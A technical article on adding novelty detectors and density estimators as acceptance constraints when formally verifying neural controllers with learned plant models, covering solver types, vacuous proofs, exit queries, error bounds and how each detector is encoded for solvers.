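# Density estimators and novelty detectors as constraints in the verification of neural control loops

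## Background: learned plant models, verification queries and detectors

Neural network verification proves properties of a trained network for every input in a region, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. In control engineering, the proof is often about a closed loop. A controller reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and picks a control input; the plant moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Any proof about the loop needs a description of the plant. Where nobody has good equations, that description may be a neural network trained on recordings of the plant's behaviour. The proof then holds for the learned model, but whether it also holds for the plant depends on how well the model predicts, and neural networks can predict badly in regions their training data didn't cover. One remedy is to add another trained model to the proof, a detector of unfamiliar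 inputs, and consider only the states and controls that the detector accepts.

### The closed loop

The controller π, usually a neural network, maps the state x to a control u = π(x). The learned plant model f is a network trained on recorded transitions to predict the next state x′ = f(x, u). A safety question also needs an initial set X₀ of possible starting states, an unsafe set B, and a finite horizon of K steps. The loop is safe if no trajectory that starts in X₀ enters B within K steps.

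Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, pose the problem in almost exactly this form, using the example of a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles. They assume that f is a ReLU network (one built from rectified linear units, max(0, z)) and that it is "known for verification purposes". They justify this by arguing that such networks can represent many known dynamical systems exactly or approximately. This is reasonable when the network has been fitted densely to known equations. But if it was fitted to a machine's logs, the assumption treats f as if it were the plant, although the two differ in some states and usually nobody has identified which.

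Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, bound the states that a loop can reach in systems of up to 72 dimensions. They cover disturbances, including modelling error, with a box around the starting state. Such a box can account for small modelling errors, but not for a model that is plainly wrong in some region.

### What a solver does where the model extrapolates

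A ReLU network returns a value for every input, even where it has no training data. For example, a plant with a single state variable and no control might follow the true law x′ = x². If the recordings cover only states between 0 and 1, training could produce f(x) = 0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5), which is never off by more than 0.0625 on that range. A one-step verification query might then use an initial set from −3 to 3. If the unsafe set is x′ ≤ −1, a solver can return x = −3, where the model predicts −1.5. This violation is spurious because a square is never negative. If the unsafe set is x′ ≥ 5, the solver proves safety because f never exceeds 4 on the initial set, although the real plant goes from 3 to 9.

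An engineer can expose the false alarm by running the plant, or a good simulator, from x = −3, but can't check the false proof this way because it doesn't identify a state to test.

Research on planning with learned models shows how easily a search reaches these regions. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, describe planning as an adversarial attack by an agent on its own model. They trained a network on data from a simulated chemical reactor, then optimized the valve settings to raise the product rate from 100 to 130 kmol/h. The predicted trajectory differed widely from the reactor's actual behavior under those settings, and the plan broke the 300 kPa pressure limit. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the same effect on a maze task.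 Gradient descent steadily improved the plan according to the model, but the true distance to the goal did not improve. A cruder planner that samples candidate plans showed almost no gap between predicted and true performance.

This is usually called model exploitation. These experiments involve planners, so they apply to verification solvers only by analogy. Solvers should be more prone to the problem, because an exhaustive search cannot miss a spurious violation by luck, as a sampler can.

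A learned model can also make the opposite error and predict that a dangerous path is safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a small example. A simulated car has to avoid two regions, and the training data contain no instance of the car entering one of them. Rolled forward along a path into that region, the model predicted that the car "teleported" out of it to a safe position, so a proof that relied on those predictions would certify the path as safe.

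Low training error gives no protection here. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that a learned model's accuracy is certain only on average over the recorded data, which may include few or no visits to some states. This problem is worse in control than in image classification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems. Its proposers note that most benchmarks check a small neighbourhood of a data sample or part of the state space, while theirs requires a property to hold throughout the state space.

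### Verification queries and three families of solver

A verification query asks a solver whether any input satisfies a list of constraints and also violates the safety property. For the loop, the query is to find states x₀, …, x_K such that

x₀ ∈ X₀, u_t = π(x_t), x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), and x_t ∈ B for some t.

To pose a verification query, engineers usually unroll the control loop by copying the controller and plant model once per time step into a single large network. The desired answer is "unsatisfiable", which means that no trajectory in the model violates the property being checked. A "satisfiable" answer comes with a counterexample.

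The weighted sums in a ReLU network are easy for a solver. The ReLUs are harder because each one is either active (its output equals its input z) or inactive (its output is 0). A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these states, and the verification problem is NP-complete. A *complete* solver will answer any query given enough time. An *incomplete* solver uses an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. If this set does not overlap the unsafe set, the network cannot produce an unsafe output. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

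**Satisfiability solving.** These solvers combine a logical search over cases with a procedure for arithmetic. Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, which handles linear constraints, to ReLUs. It gives each ReLU an input variable z and an output variable y, lets them temporarily violate the rule y = max(0, z), and then repairs violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU only when necessary, assuming that it is active or inactive and backtracking if the assumption leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of a family of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

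**Mixed-integer programming.** Here each undecided ReLU becomes a handful of linear inequalities plus a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a lower bound L < 0 and an upper bound U > 0, then y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

A standard optimizer then solves the encoded problem. If the bounds already fix the sign of z, the solver needs no binary variable, so much of the work goes into tightening the bounds beforehand. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handled image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs this way, largely because most ReLUs kept one sign over the small input regions they considered. In a control query over a wide range of states, fewer ReLUs are likely to keep one sign.

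**Bound propagation with branching.** These solvers replace each undecided ReLU with one straight line above it and another below it, then carry the lines back through the network to get a bound in terms of the input. This takes little compute and runs well on graphics processors, but it is an over-approximation. The toy model shows how the bound can be too loose and how branching tightens it. Suppose we want to know whether the state can drop by more than 1 in a single step. The change is f(x) − x = −0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5), and its true minimum between −3 and 3 is −0.25, so the state cannot drop that far. But replacing the ReLU with the lower line 0 gives a bound of −1.5, which doesn't rule out such a drop.

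The solver therefore branches, treating x ≥ 0.5 and x < 0.5 as separate cases in which the ReLU is exactly linear. Plain bound propagation ignores the case condition when it computes the bound, and gets −2 in one case and −1.5 in the other, no better than before. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the condition in the bound with an adjustable multiplier β ≥ 0. With β = 0.5, both cases give −0.25, which is enough to settle the query. In an example this small, changing the slope of the lower line would also have worked, and solvers tune that slope too. The method is complete again because the solver can, if necessary, keep branching until it has split every undecided ReLU.

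Verifiers now often combine methods from different families. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, is a bound-propagation solver that uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, combines satisfiability-style search with over-approximation. Even complete verifiers can still run out of time before they settle a property. In one test that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of image classifiers and timed out on 2,994.

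Each extra step in the horizon deepens the unrolled network, and Wu and colleagues note that the bounds then get looser for a fixed amount of branching. In step-by-step analysis, looseness in one step's bounds carries over to the next, as Everett (2021) describes in *Neural Network Verification in Control*.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector is a trained model that assigns each input a *score* for how unfamiliar it is compared with the training data. The detector rejects inputs that score above a *threshold* τ, and the inputs that score at or below τ form the accepted set. A higher score always means a less familiar input, so a probability density must be negated before it can serve as a score.

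An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. The score is the reconstruction error, typically the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. After training on familiar inputs, the error should be small on similar inputs and large elsewhere, but Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) stress in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* that ordinary autoencoder training has no mechanism to keep unfamiliar inputs from being rebuilt well.

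A *normalizing flow* estimates a probability density. It is an invertible network g that maps the data onto a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, whose density p_Z has a formula. The density of an input v then follows from the change-of-variables rule,

log p(v) = log p_Z(g(v)) + log |det J(v)|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g and its determinant measures how much g stretches or shrinks space near v. The score is −log p(v). Since a density must integrate to 1, training that raises it on the data has to lower it somewhere else, which is the pressure that autoencoders lack. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, use a flow in this role for control, and count a state and action as in-distribution when their density exceeds a chosen level.

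*One-class classifiers* learn a boundary around the data without estimating its density. A one-class support vector machine adds up an input's weighted similarities to selected training points and rejects the input if the total is too low. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a network to map the training data close to a fixed centre and scores an input by the squared distance of its output from that centre. An isolation forest splits the data at random with many decision trees and counts the splits needed to isolate an input. Unusual inputs take fewer splits, so a lower average count gives a higher score.

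All of these detectors can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* occurs when the detector accepts an input unlike the training data, and a *false rejection* occurs when it rejects an input that the training data cover. Lowering τ reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. False acceptances are much worse for verification because they let the proof rely on the model's bad predictions, whereas false rejections shrink the region that the proof covers.

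Unfortunately, false rejections, which are harmless, are easier to control than false acceptances. Seo and colleagues score a transition by how much several networks disagree about it. They set the threshold using held-out familiar transitions, so that a new familiar transition passes with at least a chosen probability. This limits false rejections but not false acceptances, because nobody has a representative sample of what the training data left out.

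### Why state and control belong together

The plant model takes a pair (x, u) as input, and a pair can be missing from the training data even when x and u each appear in it. For example, a drone's logs may contain many records of full thrust near the ground and of hovering just below the ceiling, but none of full thrust just below the ceiling. A detector that checks only the state accepts this last case, and so would a separate check on the control. Such new pairs are not unusual, because the controller under verification is often not the one that flew the drone when the data were recorded.

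Checking the predicted next state instead does not solve the problem. Seo and colleagues observe that learned models tend to produce familiar-looking predictions from unfamiliar inputs. In their car example, the position after the jump is ordinary, but the combination of state and control that led there reveals the error.

### The acceptance constraint

Milder versions of the remedy are common in planning. Boney and colleagues subtract an autoencoder's error from the planner's objective. On a simulated running robot this raised the average return of a sampling planner from 10,955 to 12,967, and made a gradient-based planner, which had failed completely without it, reach 12,796. MOReL, a method that the survey *World Models* (2026) describes, ends a simulated trajectory once it leaves the range of the data. Verification needs a condition that a solver can enforce exactly, and the natural one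 is to add to the query, at every step whose prediction counts, the acceptance constraint

s(x, u) ≤ τ,

where s is the detector's score. In the toy example a detector that accepted only states from 0 to 1 would remove the spurious violation at −3. It would also shrink the claim that x′ stays below 5 to the states where that claim is true.

The formula leaves two questions open. One is how much computation the query takes. The score is usually a network itself, and the solver has to reason about it alongside the controller and the plant model, possibly once per time step. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language that the competition introduced in 2026, allows several networks in one query, which makes such queries easier to write but not necessarily easier to solve.

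The other is reliability. A solver looking for violations will now look among the detector's false acceptances, because the plant model can be wrong there. Boney and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a network added to guard a model "will itself have weaknesses which planning will then exploit". They argued that denoising autoencoders avoid this problem, but their evidence is that planners achieved better returns, which is much weaker than an exhaustive search that finds no weaknesses. Even a flawless detector would not be enough, because, as Kang and colleagues concede, resemblance to the training data does not guarantee an accurate prediction.

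## What is proved when only accepted states count

With the acceptance constraint, an "unsatisfiable" answer covers only trajectories that the detector has accepted at every step so far. Once the detector rejects a trajectory, the proof no longer covers it, whatever happens next.

### The formula and its negation

For a horizon of K steps, the property is that for every k from 0 to K, and for all states and controls,

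[x₀ ∈ X₀ and, for every t < k: u_t = π(x_t), s(x_t, u_t) ≤ τ, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)] ⟹ x_k ∉ B.

Everything to the left of the arrow is an assumption, including the detector. A solver looks for counterexamples, so it needs the negation. An implication fails only when its assumption is true and its conclusion false, so the negation keeps the left side and reverses the right. For each k, the solver has to find states and controls with

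x₀ ∈ X₀,
u_t = π(x_t), s(x_t, u_t) ≤ τ, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) for t = 0, …, k − 1,
x_k ∈ B.

If no k up to K has a solution, the property holds. This is the safety query.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) used a detector as an assumption in this way for image classifiers. Their property is d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε → P, where g is an autoencoder and d measures the reconstruction error. They wanted to stop solvers from returning counterexamples unlike any real data. In a control loop, the assumption applies at every step. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), a framework for verifying reinforcement-learning controllers, uses a bounded model checking formula of the same form. The constraints on every state appear to the left of the arrow, and the depth k increases from 1.

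Each k needs its own query. The detector doesn't have to accept x_k, the state under test, because the query makes no prediction from it. Recordings of a working machine seldom include crashes, so a detector will usually reject a crashed state. If a single K-step query required acceptance at every step before K and the machine crashed at step 2, the detector would reject the crashed state, and the solver would discard the whole trajectory, including the crash.

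### Trajectories that leave the accepted set

An implication is *vacuously* true when its assumption is false. Once a trajectory leaves the accepted set, the assumption is false at every later step, so the property holds vacuously at those steps.

For example, suppose a loop has a single state variable and follows the law x′ = 1.5x, which already includes the controller. The learned model reproduces this law perfectly, so there are no prediction errors. The detector accepts |x| ≤ 1, the initial set is [0, 0.8], the unsafe set is x ≥ 2, and the horizon is three steps.

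The safety query has no solution. No starting state is unsafe, and every later tested state follows an accepted one. Accepted states are at most 1, so the states that follow them are at most 1.5. However, the trajectory 0.8 → 1.2 → 1.8 → 2.7 is unsafe at the third step. The query does not include this trajectory because the detector rejects 1.2 and the constraint excludes every state after it.

The gap is large even in this tiny example. Since x₂ = 2.25x₀, the solver examines all three steps only for starting states up to 0.444. All starting states from 0.593 upward, about a quarter of the initial set, end in the unsafe set.

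Proving the property over a longer horizon wouldn't help. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) prove properties for runs of any length by *k-induction*, which considers sequences of k steps starting from arbitrary states as well as initial ones. In the example, k = 1 is enough because no accepted state leads beyond 1.5. The conditional property therefore holds for runs of any length, but the plant is still unsafe after three steps.

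Hardware engineers have known about this problem for decades. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard example: "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" is true of a system that never produces a request. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a test that uses a second formula, which states that the precondition never occurs, and a behaviour that satisfies it is vacuous.

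For a control loop, checking that some trajectory meets the assumptions is not enough. In the example, the trajectory 0.4 → 0.6 → 0.9 meets them all, but the proof still does not cover the trajectory that starts at 0.8. The solver has to search for any trajectory that leaves the set of accepted states.

### The exit query

The extra query is whether an accepted state can lead to a rejected one. For each k from 0 to K − 1, the solver looks for a solution to

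x₀ ∈ X₀, the same constraints as before for t < k, and s(x_k, π(x_k)) > τ.

The case k = 0 checks that the detector accepts the whole initial set. In the example, the solver would return 0.8 → 1.2 at k = 1. If the exit query has no solution for any k, every trajectory of the model stays in the accepted set for as long as the query uses f, and the safety proof covers every starting state. Shrinking the initial set to [0, 0.4] achieves this, since x₂ is then at most 0.9. The exit query evaluates f only on accepted pairs, so it doesn't reintroduce extrapolation.

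*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a general rule called assume-guarantee reasoning, which requires two proofs. The first shows that part of a system is safe under an assumption, and the second shows that the rest of the system always meets that assumption. An "unsatisfiable" result for a safety query provides only the first proof.

A version that takes less computation drops the initial set and looks for *any* accepted pair that leads to a rejected one in a single step. It needs only one copy of the plant model, however long the horizon is. If no such pair exists, the accepted set is *invariant*, meaning the loop never leaves it once inside. Accepted sets often fail this test because their shape comes from the data rather than the plant's motion. In the example, shortening the initial set doesn't help, because 0.8 is still an accepted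 state.

Kang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an accepted action leads to a state where no accepted action exists. They address it with a function G(x, u) that is never lower than the negated log density and for which some next action always keeps G from rising. A controller can then stay inside any region where G is below a chosen level. How much of the dense region remains depends on how the engineers collected the data. In their example of a plant that spirals outward when left alone, the high-density region in which a controller could stay was very small when the data came from random controls, but most of the dense region remained when the data came from a noisy stabilizing controller. G is still not enough for verification, because it guarantees only that *some* control keeps the plant inside, and π may choose another one.

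### A monitor with a fallback

If the exit query finds a solution, engineers can instead run the detector on the real machine and switch controllers when it rejects a state. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) treat closed-loop proofs this way. The guarantee is void once an assumption fails, so the system should switch to a backup controller, perform a recovery maneuver or ask a person for help.

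The timing of the switch matters. Suppose the plant in the example also has a fallback that can push the state down. A monitor that switches only at a rejected state hands over at 1.2 or even 1.5, where nobody trusts the learned model, so the safety argument for the fallback must come from another source, such as the physics of a brake. A monitor that looks one step ahead can compute f(0.8) = 1.2, which the detector rejects, and switch at 0.8. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes such a monitor, which checks a region ahead of the system so that the fail-safe starts before the system leaves the certified region.

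Seo and colleagues count an exit from the accepted states as a failure. They add every transition whose score is too high to the set of known failures, then train a monitor and a fallback policy to avoid both kinds of failure. A verification query can make the same change by adding rejected pairs to B. But Seo and colleagues train their fallback with reinforcement learning, and they state that the method doesn't formally guarantee zero failures. A complete proof would also have to verify the fallback.

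### Raising and lowering the threshold

Raising τ adds pairs to the accepted set and removes none, so a safety proof at one threshold also holds at every lower threshold. The strongest claim comes from the highest τ at which the safety query has no solution. If τ is below every possible score, the accepted set is empty, and the solver trivially proves any property that the initial set itself doesn't violate.

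In the example the score is |x| and the model is perfect, which gives the following results:

| Threshold τ | Share of starting states examined for all three steps | Safety query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | no solution |
| 1.0 | 56% | no solution |
| 1.4 | 78% | violation, e.g. 0.6 → 0.9 → 1.35 → 2.025 |
| 1.8 | 100% | violation |

This evidence supports raising τ as far as possible only if the model is perfect outside its data, and real models aren't. Suppose that the recordings cover only |x| ≤ 1 and that training produced f(x) = 1.5x − 1.5·max(0, x − 1), which is exact on the data and stays at 1.5 above it. At τ = 1.4 the states between 1 and 1.4 are false acceptances. The solver now finds no violation, because the model predicts 1.5 where the plant reaches 2.025. Raising τ from 1 to 1.4 therefore makes the proved claim stronger but false.

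At τ = 1.5 the exit query has no solution either, since the model predicts 0.8 → 1.2 → 1.5 → 1.5. The plant still reaches 2.7. So the exit query can rule out vacuous proofs, but not proofs whose conclusion is false of the plant.

Seo and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold in a simulated car task whose recordings never entered the failure region. With their calibrated threshold, the safety monitor recognized 95% of unsafe states and passed 93% of safe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, the monitor recognized only 43% of unsafe states. With it lowered by 0.3 instead, the monitor recognized 96% of unsafe states but passed only 85% of safe ones.

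A very low threshold also causes a practical problem when a monitor enforces it. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that if a proof holds only under trivially narrow assumptions, few real runs will satisfy them, and the monitor will raise alarms constantly.

### From the learned model to the real plant

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe multi-step verification for dynamics that are known or that can be conservatively approximated. A learned plant model is neither until someone bounds its error. Write F for the true plant. A proof about f transfers to F if there is a number ε such that

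‖F(x, u) − f(x, u)‖ ≤ ε for every accepted pair (x, u),

and if both the safety query and the exit query allow for that error at every step:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + d_t, with ‖d_t‖ ≤ ε.

If the real plant is at an accepted pair, its next state differs from the prediction by at most ε, so some permitted d_t reproduces that next state exactly. If the exit query has no solution, the next pair is also accepted and the argument repeats. Every real trajectory up to the horizon is therefore one that the solver showed to be safe. With a monitor in place of the exit query, this guarantee holds only until the monitor switches.

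The error bound ε has to cover the whole accepted set, including false acceptances. In the flattened model above, ε is 0 over |x| ≤ 1 but 0.75 over |x| ≤ 1.5. With ε = 0.75, the solver would correctly find a violation.

Even small errors reduce what can be proved, because they accumulate. Under the law x′ = 1.5x, errors of up to ε per step can add up to (1 + 1.5 + 2.25)ε = 4.75ε after three steps. With ε = 0.1, the shortened initial set [0, 0.4] no longer passes the exit query at τ = 1, because x₂ can reach 1.15. The initial set has to shrink again, to about [0, 0.33].

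Writing the error into the query is easy. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, unroll a loop into one graph with a separate bounded disturbance as an input at each step, then apply bound propagation to the graph. This adds inputs but no ReLUs. But they assume that the size of the disturbance is known beforehand, and finding it is the hard part for a learned plant model.

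A solver can check the bound only if engineers have equations for F. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) and *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) both replace known equations with a network and a certified bound on its error, so a safety proof for the replacement also holds for the original system. A violation found in the replacement may not occur in the original system, because the counterexample can rely on errors that the bound allows but the network never makes.

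An average error on a test set can't replace ε. An average of 0.01, for example, guarantees only that at most a tenth of the test transitions have errors of 0.1 or more. It doesn't limit how large those errors are or identify where they occur, and a solver can use the worst of them. The average also leaves out states that the recordings missed. Shen and Chou, who train their models on an average squared error, say that their guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics and suggest adding calibrated error bounds. The largest test error would be a better start, but it doesn't bound the error between test points.

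Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, fill in those points with an assumption about how fast the error can change. If F − f has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

ε = L·b + e,

where e is the largest error at the training points and b is the largest distance from any point in the trusted region to its nearest training point. In their one-dimensional illustration L is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, which gives ε ≈ 0.19. The trusted region consists of balls around training points, so it amounts to the accepted set of a simple detector that scores inputs by their distance to the data. Here the price of a higher threshold is explicit: larger balls mean a larger b and so a larger ε.

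In a two-dimensional test, the plant never strayed more than 0.199 from its plan over 70 runs with feedback control, within the guaranteed limit of 0.215. Plans not confined to the trusted region were off by as much as 15.2.

The guarantee is only probabilistic, because the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slopes among sampled pairs. They need three such constants, and each estimate has a 97.5% chance of being large enough, so the guarantee holds with a probability of about 93%. That figure is valid only in the limit of many samples. They also assume that the plant is deterministic.

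The method also needs a lot of data. The training set for a simulated drone with six state variables and six controls had nine million transitions, all near hover. In 12 dimensions, halving the distance between evenly spread points requires about 4,096 times as many points.

Autoencoders and flows can work with less data, but no formula relates their scores to the size of f's errors. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) even derives conditions under which a detector must accept transitions that the model predicts badly.

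## How each detector is written as constraints

An engineer must write the score in the acceptance constraint s(x, u) ≤ τ using arithmetic that the solver supports. Solvers built for ReLU networks handle linear equations and inequalities, plus choices between cases. Some mixed-integer solvers also handle squares. Few tools can handle exponentials, and those tend to be slow. The score's formula therefore determines which solvers the engineer can use. From here on, v stands for the pair (x, u) written as one vector with n entries.

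### Autoencoders

Xie and colleagues wrote their image properties in a small specification language, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL). A NESAL property consists of a condition on the inputs, a list of network calls, and a condition on the inputs and outputs together. It holds if all inputs that meet the first condition also meet the last one once the networks have run. With a network f under verification and an autoencoder g, the property is

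{true} y₁ ← f(v), y₂ ← g(v) {d(v, y₂) ≤ ε → P(v, y₁)}.

Here d is a distance, P is the original property and ε is the threshold τ. The detector appears in the last condition because its score can be computed only after g has run.

A solver has no built-in notion of f(v), so the translation replaces each call with constraints, using one variable for each neuron's output. For a ReLU neuron with inputs a_j, weights w_j and bias b, they are

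z = Σ_j w_j a_j + b, z ≤ 0 → y = 0, z > 0 → y = z.

Solvers already use these constraints for the controller and the plant model, so a ReLU autoencoder needs nothing new. Write N_f(v, y₁) and N_g(v, y₂) for all the neuron constraints of the two networks. The negated property is then

N_f(v, y₁), N_g(v, y₂), d(v, y₂) ≤ ε, and not P(v, y₁).

Xie and colleagues' first theorem is that f has the property exactly when this list of constraints is unsatisfiable. Any solution contains an input that the autoencoder accepts and that violates P. The printed theorem has "satisfiable" by mistake.

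The distance is the only new part, and a tiny autoencoder shows how it works. Suppose that in the recordings the control always roughly equals the state, and both lie between 0 and 1. The autoencoder compresses (x, u) to the single number c = max(0, (x + u)/2) and rebuilds the pair as (c, c). If the score is the largest deviation in any entry, known as the L∞ distance, then acceptance at ε = 0.1 is

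z = 0.5x + 0.5u, c = max(0, z), −0.1 ≤ x − c ≤ 0.1, −0.1 ≤ u − c ≤ 0.1.

The pair (0.5, 0.6) has c = 0.55 and an error of 0.05, so it passes. The pair (0.2, 0.8) has an error of 0.3 and fails. The pair (5, 5) is far from the data but passes with an error of zero because of a flaw in the detector, not in the encoding.

Xie and colleagues used the L∞ distance in their experiments. The L1 distance, which adds up the deviations, also stays linear if the query has an extra variable e_i for each entry:

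e_i ≥ v_i − y_i, e_i ≥ y_i − v_i, Σ_i e_i ≤ ε.

The solver can make e_i larger than the real deviation, but that only makes it harder to keep the sum below ε. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same technique to measure the distance from a candidate solution to its nearest training points.

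Autoencoders are usually trained to minimize squared error, but the constraint Σ(v_i − y_i)² ≤ τ multiplies variables together, which a solver for linear arithmetic such as Reluplex cannot represent. The constraint is convex, so a mixed-integer solver that accepts quadratic constraints can use it exactly. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, make the same distinction for balls around data. L1 and L∞ balls need only linear programming, while L2 balls need second-order cone programming, which covers a larger class of convex problems.

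An engineer can train with the squared error and then score with L∞, but the two rank inputs differently. A pair with one deviation of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.09, and a pair with four deviations of 0.2 has 0.16, so the second counts as less familiar under the squared error but more familiar under L∞. The engineer therefore has to choose the threshold again, using held-out transitions scored with L∞. The engineer can also keep the squared-error detector and give the solver a box that contains every pair the detector accepts. If the squared error is at most τ, no single deviation exceeds √τ, so a safety proof for all pairs within that bound also covers the accepted pairs.

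Xie and colleagues recommend training a specification network on different data from the network under verification, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. For a learned plant model, only the advice about architecture applies, because the detector has to learn where that model's own training data lie.

The query now contains several networks that read the same v. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network, so users merged their networks into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that merging stops a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and that engineers don't deploy the merged file. In version 2.0 a query can declare two networks equal, which suits an unrolled loop with the same detector at every step. Assertions in version 2.0 are built from addition, multiplication and comparisons,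 joined by "and" and "or". They can express a squared error but not an exponential, which would have to be part of a network file.

Solvers based on bound propagation use the acceptance constraint to discard whole boxes of inputs. If the lower bound on the score over a box exceeds τ, the detector rejects the entire box, and the solver can drop it whatever the plant model predicts there. A loose bound on the score slows the solver even when the plant model is easy to bound, because the solver keeps working on boxes that contain no accepted pair.

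### One-class classifiers

Optimizers exploit trained models much as planners do, and the usual cure is a constraint that keeps the solution near the training data, called a validity domain. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, build one from a one-class support vector machine. Their constraint is

Σ_i α_i exp(−γ‖v̂_i − v‖²) ≥ ρ.

The v̂_i are the support vectors, the training points on or outside the learned boundary. The weights α_i are positive, γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and training sets the cutoff ρ. The score is ρ minus the sum, and the threshold is 0.

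The accepted set need not be convex. Take a single variable, support vectors at 0 and 4 with weights of 0.5, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.3. At 0 and at 4 the sum is about 0.5, so the detector accepts both points. Halfway between them, at 2, the sum is only 0.018 and the detector rejects. This ability to leave gaps is the reason for using the method. The simpler choice is the convex hull of the data, which a few linear constraints describe:

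v = Σ_j w_j v̂_j, Σ_j w_j = 1, w_j ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over all training points. In the example the hull is the whole interval from 0 to 4, including the part where there are no data.

Schweidtmann and colleagues first use a topological method to check the data for holes and for gaps between clusters, and use the convex hull only if they find neither. They acknowledge that this check is not sufficient. A single banana-shaped cluster has no hole or gap, yet its hull contains a large empty region.

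The support vector machine's constraint contains exponentials. Zhu and Burer note that it is nonconvex and that a mixed-integer solver cannot represent it exactly. Schweidtmann and colleagues use global nonlinear solvers and write the constraint in two equivalent ways. One version gives every squared distance and every exponential its own variable. The other substitutes everything into one inequality in v, which leaves the solver far fewer variables to branch on and makes it much faster. Shi and colleagues add a heuristic that finds good solutions quickly, even when it cannot prove them optimal. Good solutions may be enough to run a factory, but a safety proof has to establish that no solution exists.

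A linear solver can still use an approximation of the detector, provided the approximation errs toward acceptance. The function e^(−t) curves upward, so a straight line between two points on its graph lies above the graph between those points. The squared distance also curves upward, so its tangents lie below it. Replacing the exponential with these chords and the squared distance with these tangents can only overstate how similar an input is to the data. The accepted set grows, so a safety proof for the larger set also covers the original one. However, the solver may report violations at inputs that the real detector would reject.

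**Deep SVDD** is easier to encode. Write ω for its network and c for its centre. If ω uses ReLUs, the acceptance constraint consists of its neuron constraints and one more:

N_ω(v, y), ‖y − c‖² ≤ τ.

The constraints are the same as the autoencoder's, except that there is no decoder and the distance is measured to a constant instead of to the input. Squaring the distance causes the same difficulty as before and has the same remedies.

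Deep SVDD can achieve a perfect training loss by learning a network that maps every input to the centre c. The score is then zero everywhere, so the acceptance constraint excludes nothing and the solver again searches regions where the plant model extrapolates. This makes the collapse more serious here than in ordinary anomaly detection. Designers usually guard against it by choosing a nonzero centre and leaving out the bias terms.

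**An isolation forest** contains no curves at all. Each split compares one entry v_i with a fixed cut point, so each leaf of a tree is a box. Shi and colleagues use a variable b_tℓ that is 1 if v falls into leaf ℓ of tree t and 0 otherwise. Write l_itℓ and h_itℓ for the lower and upper sides of that leaf's box in entry i. Slightly simplified, the constraints are

Σ_ℓ b_tℓ = 1 for every tree t,
Σ_ℓ l_itℓ b_tℓ ≤ v_i ≤ Σ_ℓ h_itℓ b_tℓ for every tree t and entry i,
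b_tℓ = 0 for every leaf at depth D or less.

The first line picks one leaf per tree, the second requires v to lie in the box of every chosen leaf, and the third forbids the shallow leaves. The constraints are linear except for the choice of leaves, so a mixed-integer solver can accept them without reformulation.

In the published version, Shi and colleagues subtract a small tolerance from the upper side of each box so that neighbouring boxes don't touch. This is harmless in optimization, but in a safety query it creates thin slices of the input space that belong to no leaf, so the solver never examines them. The tolerance therefore needs to be removed for verification. Neighbouring boxes then share a face, and at worst the accepted set is slightly too large.

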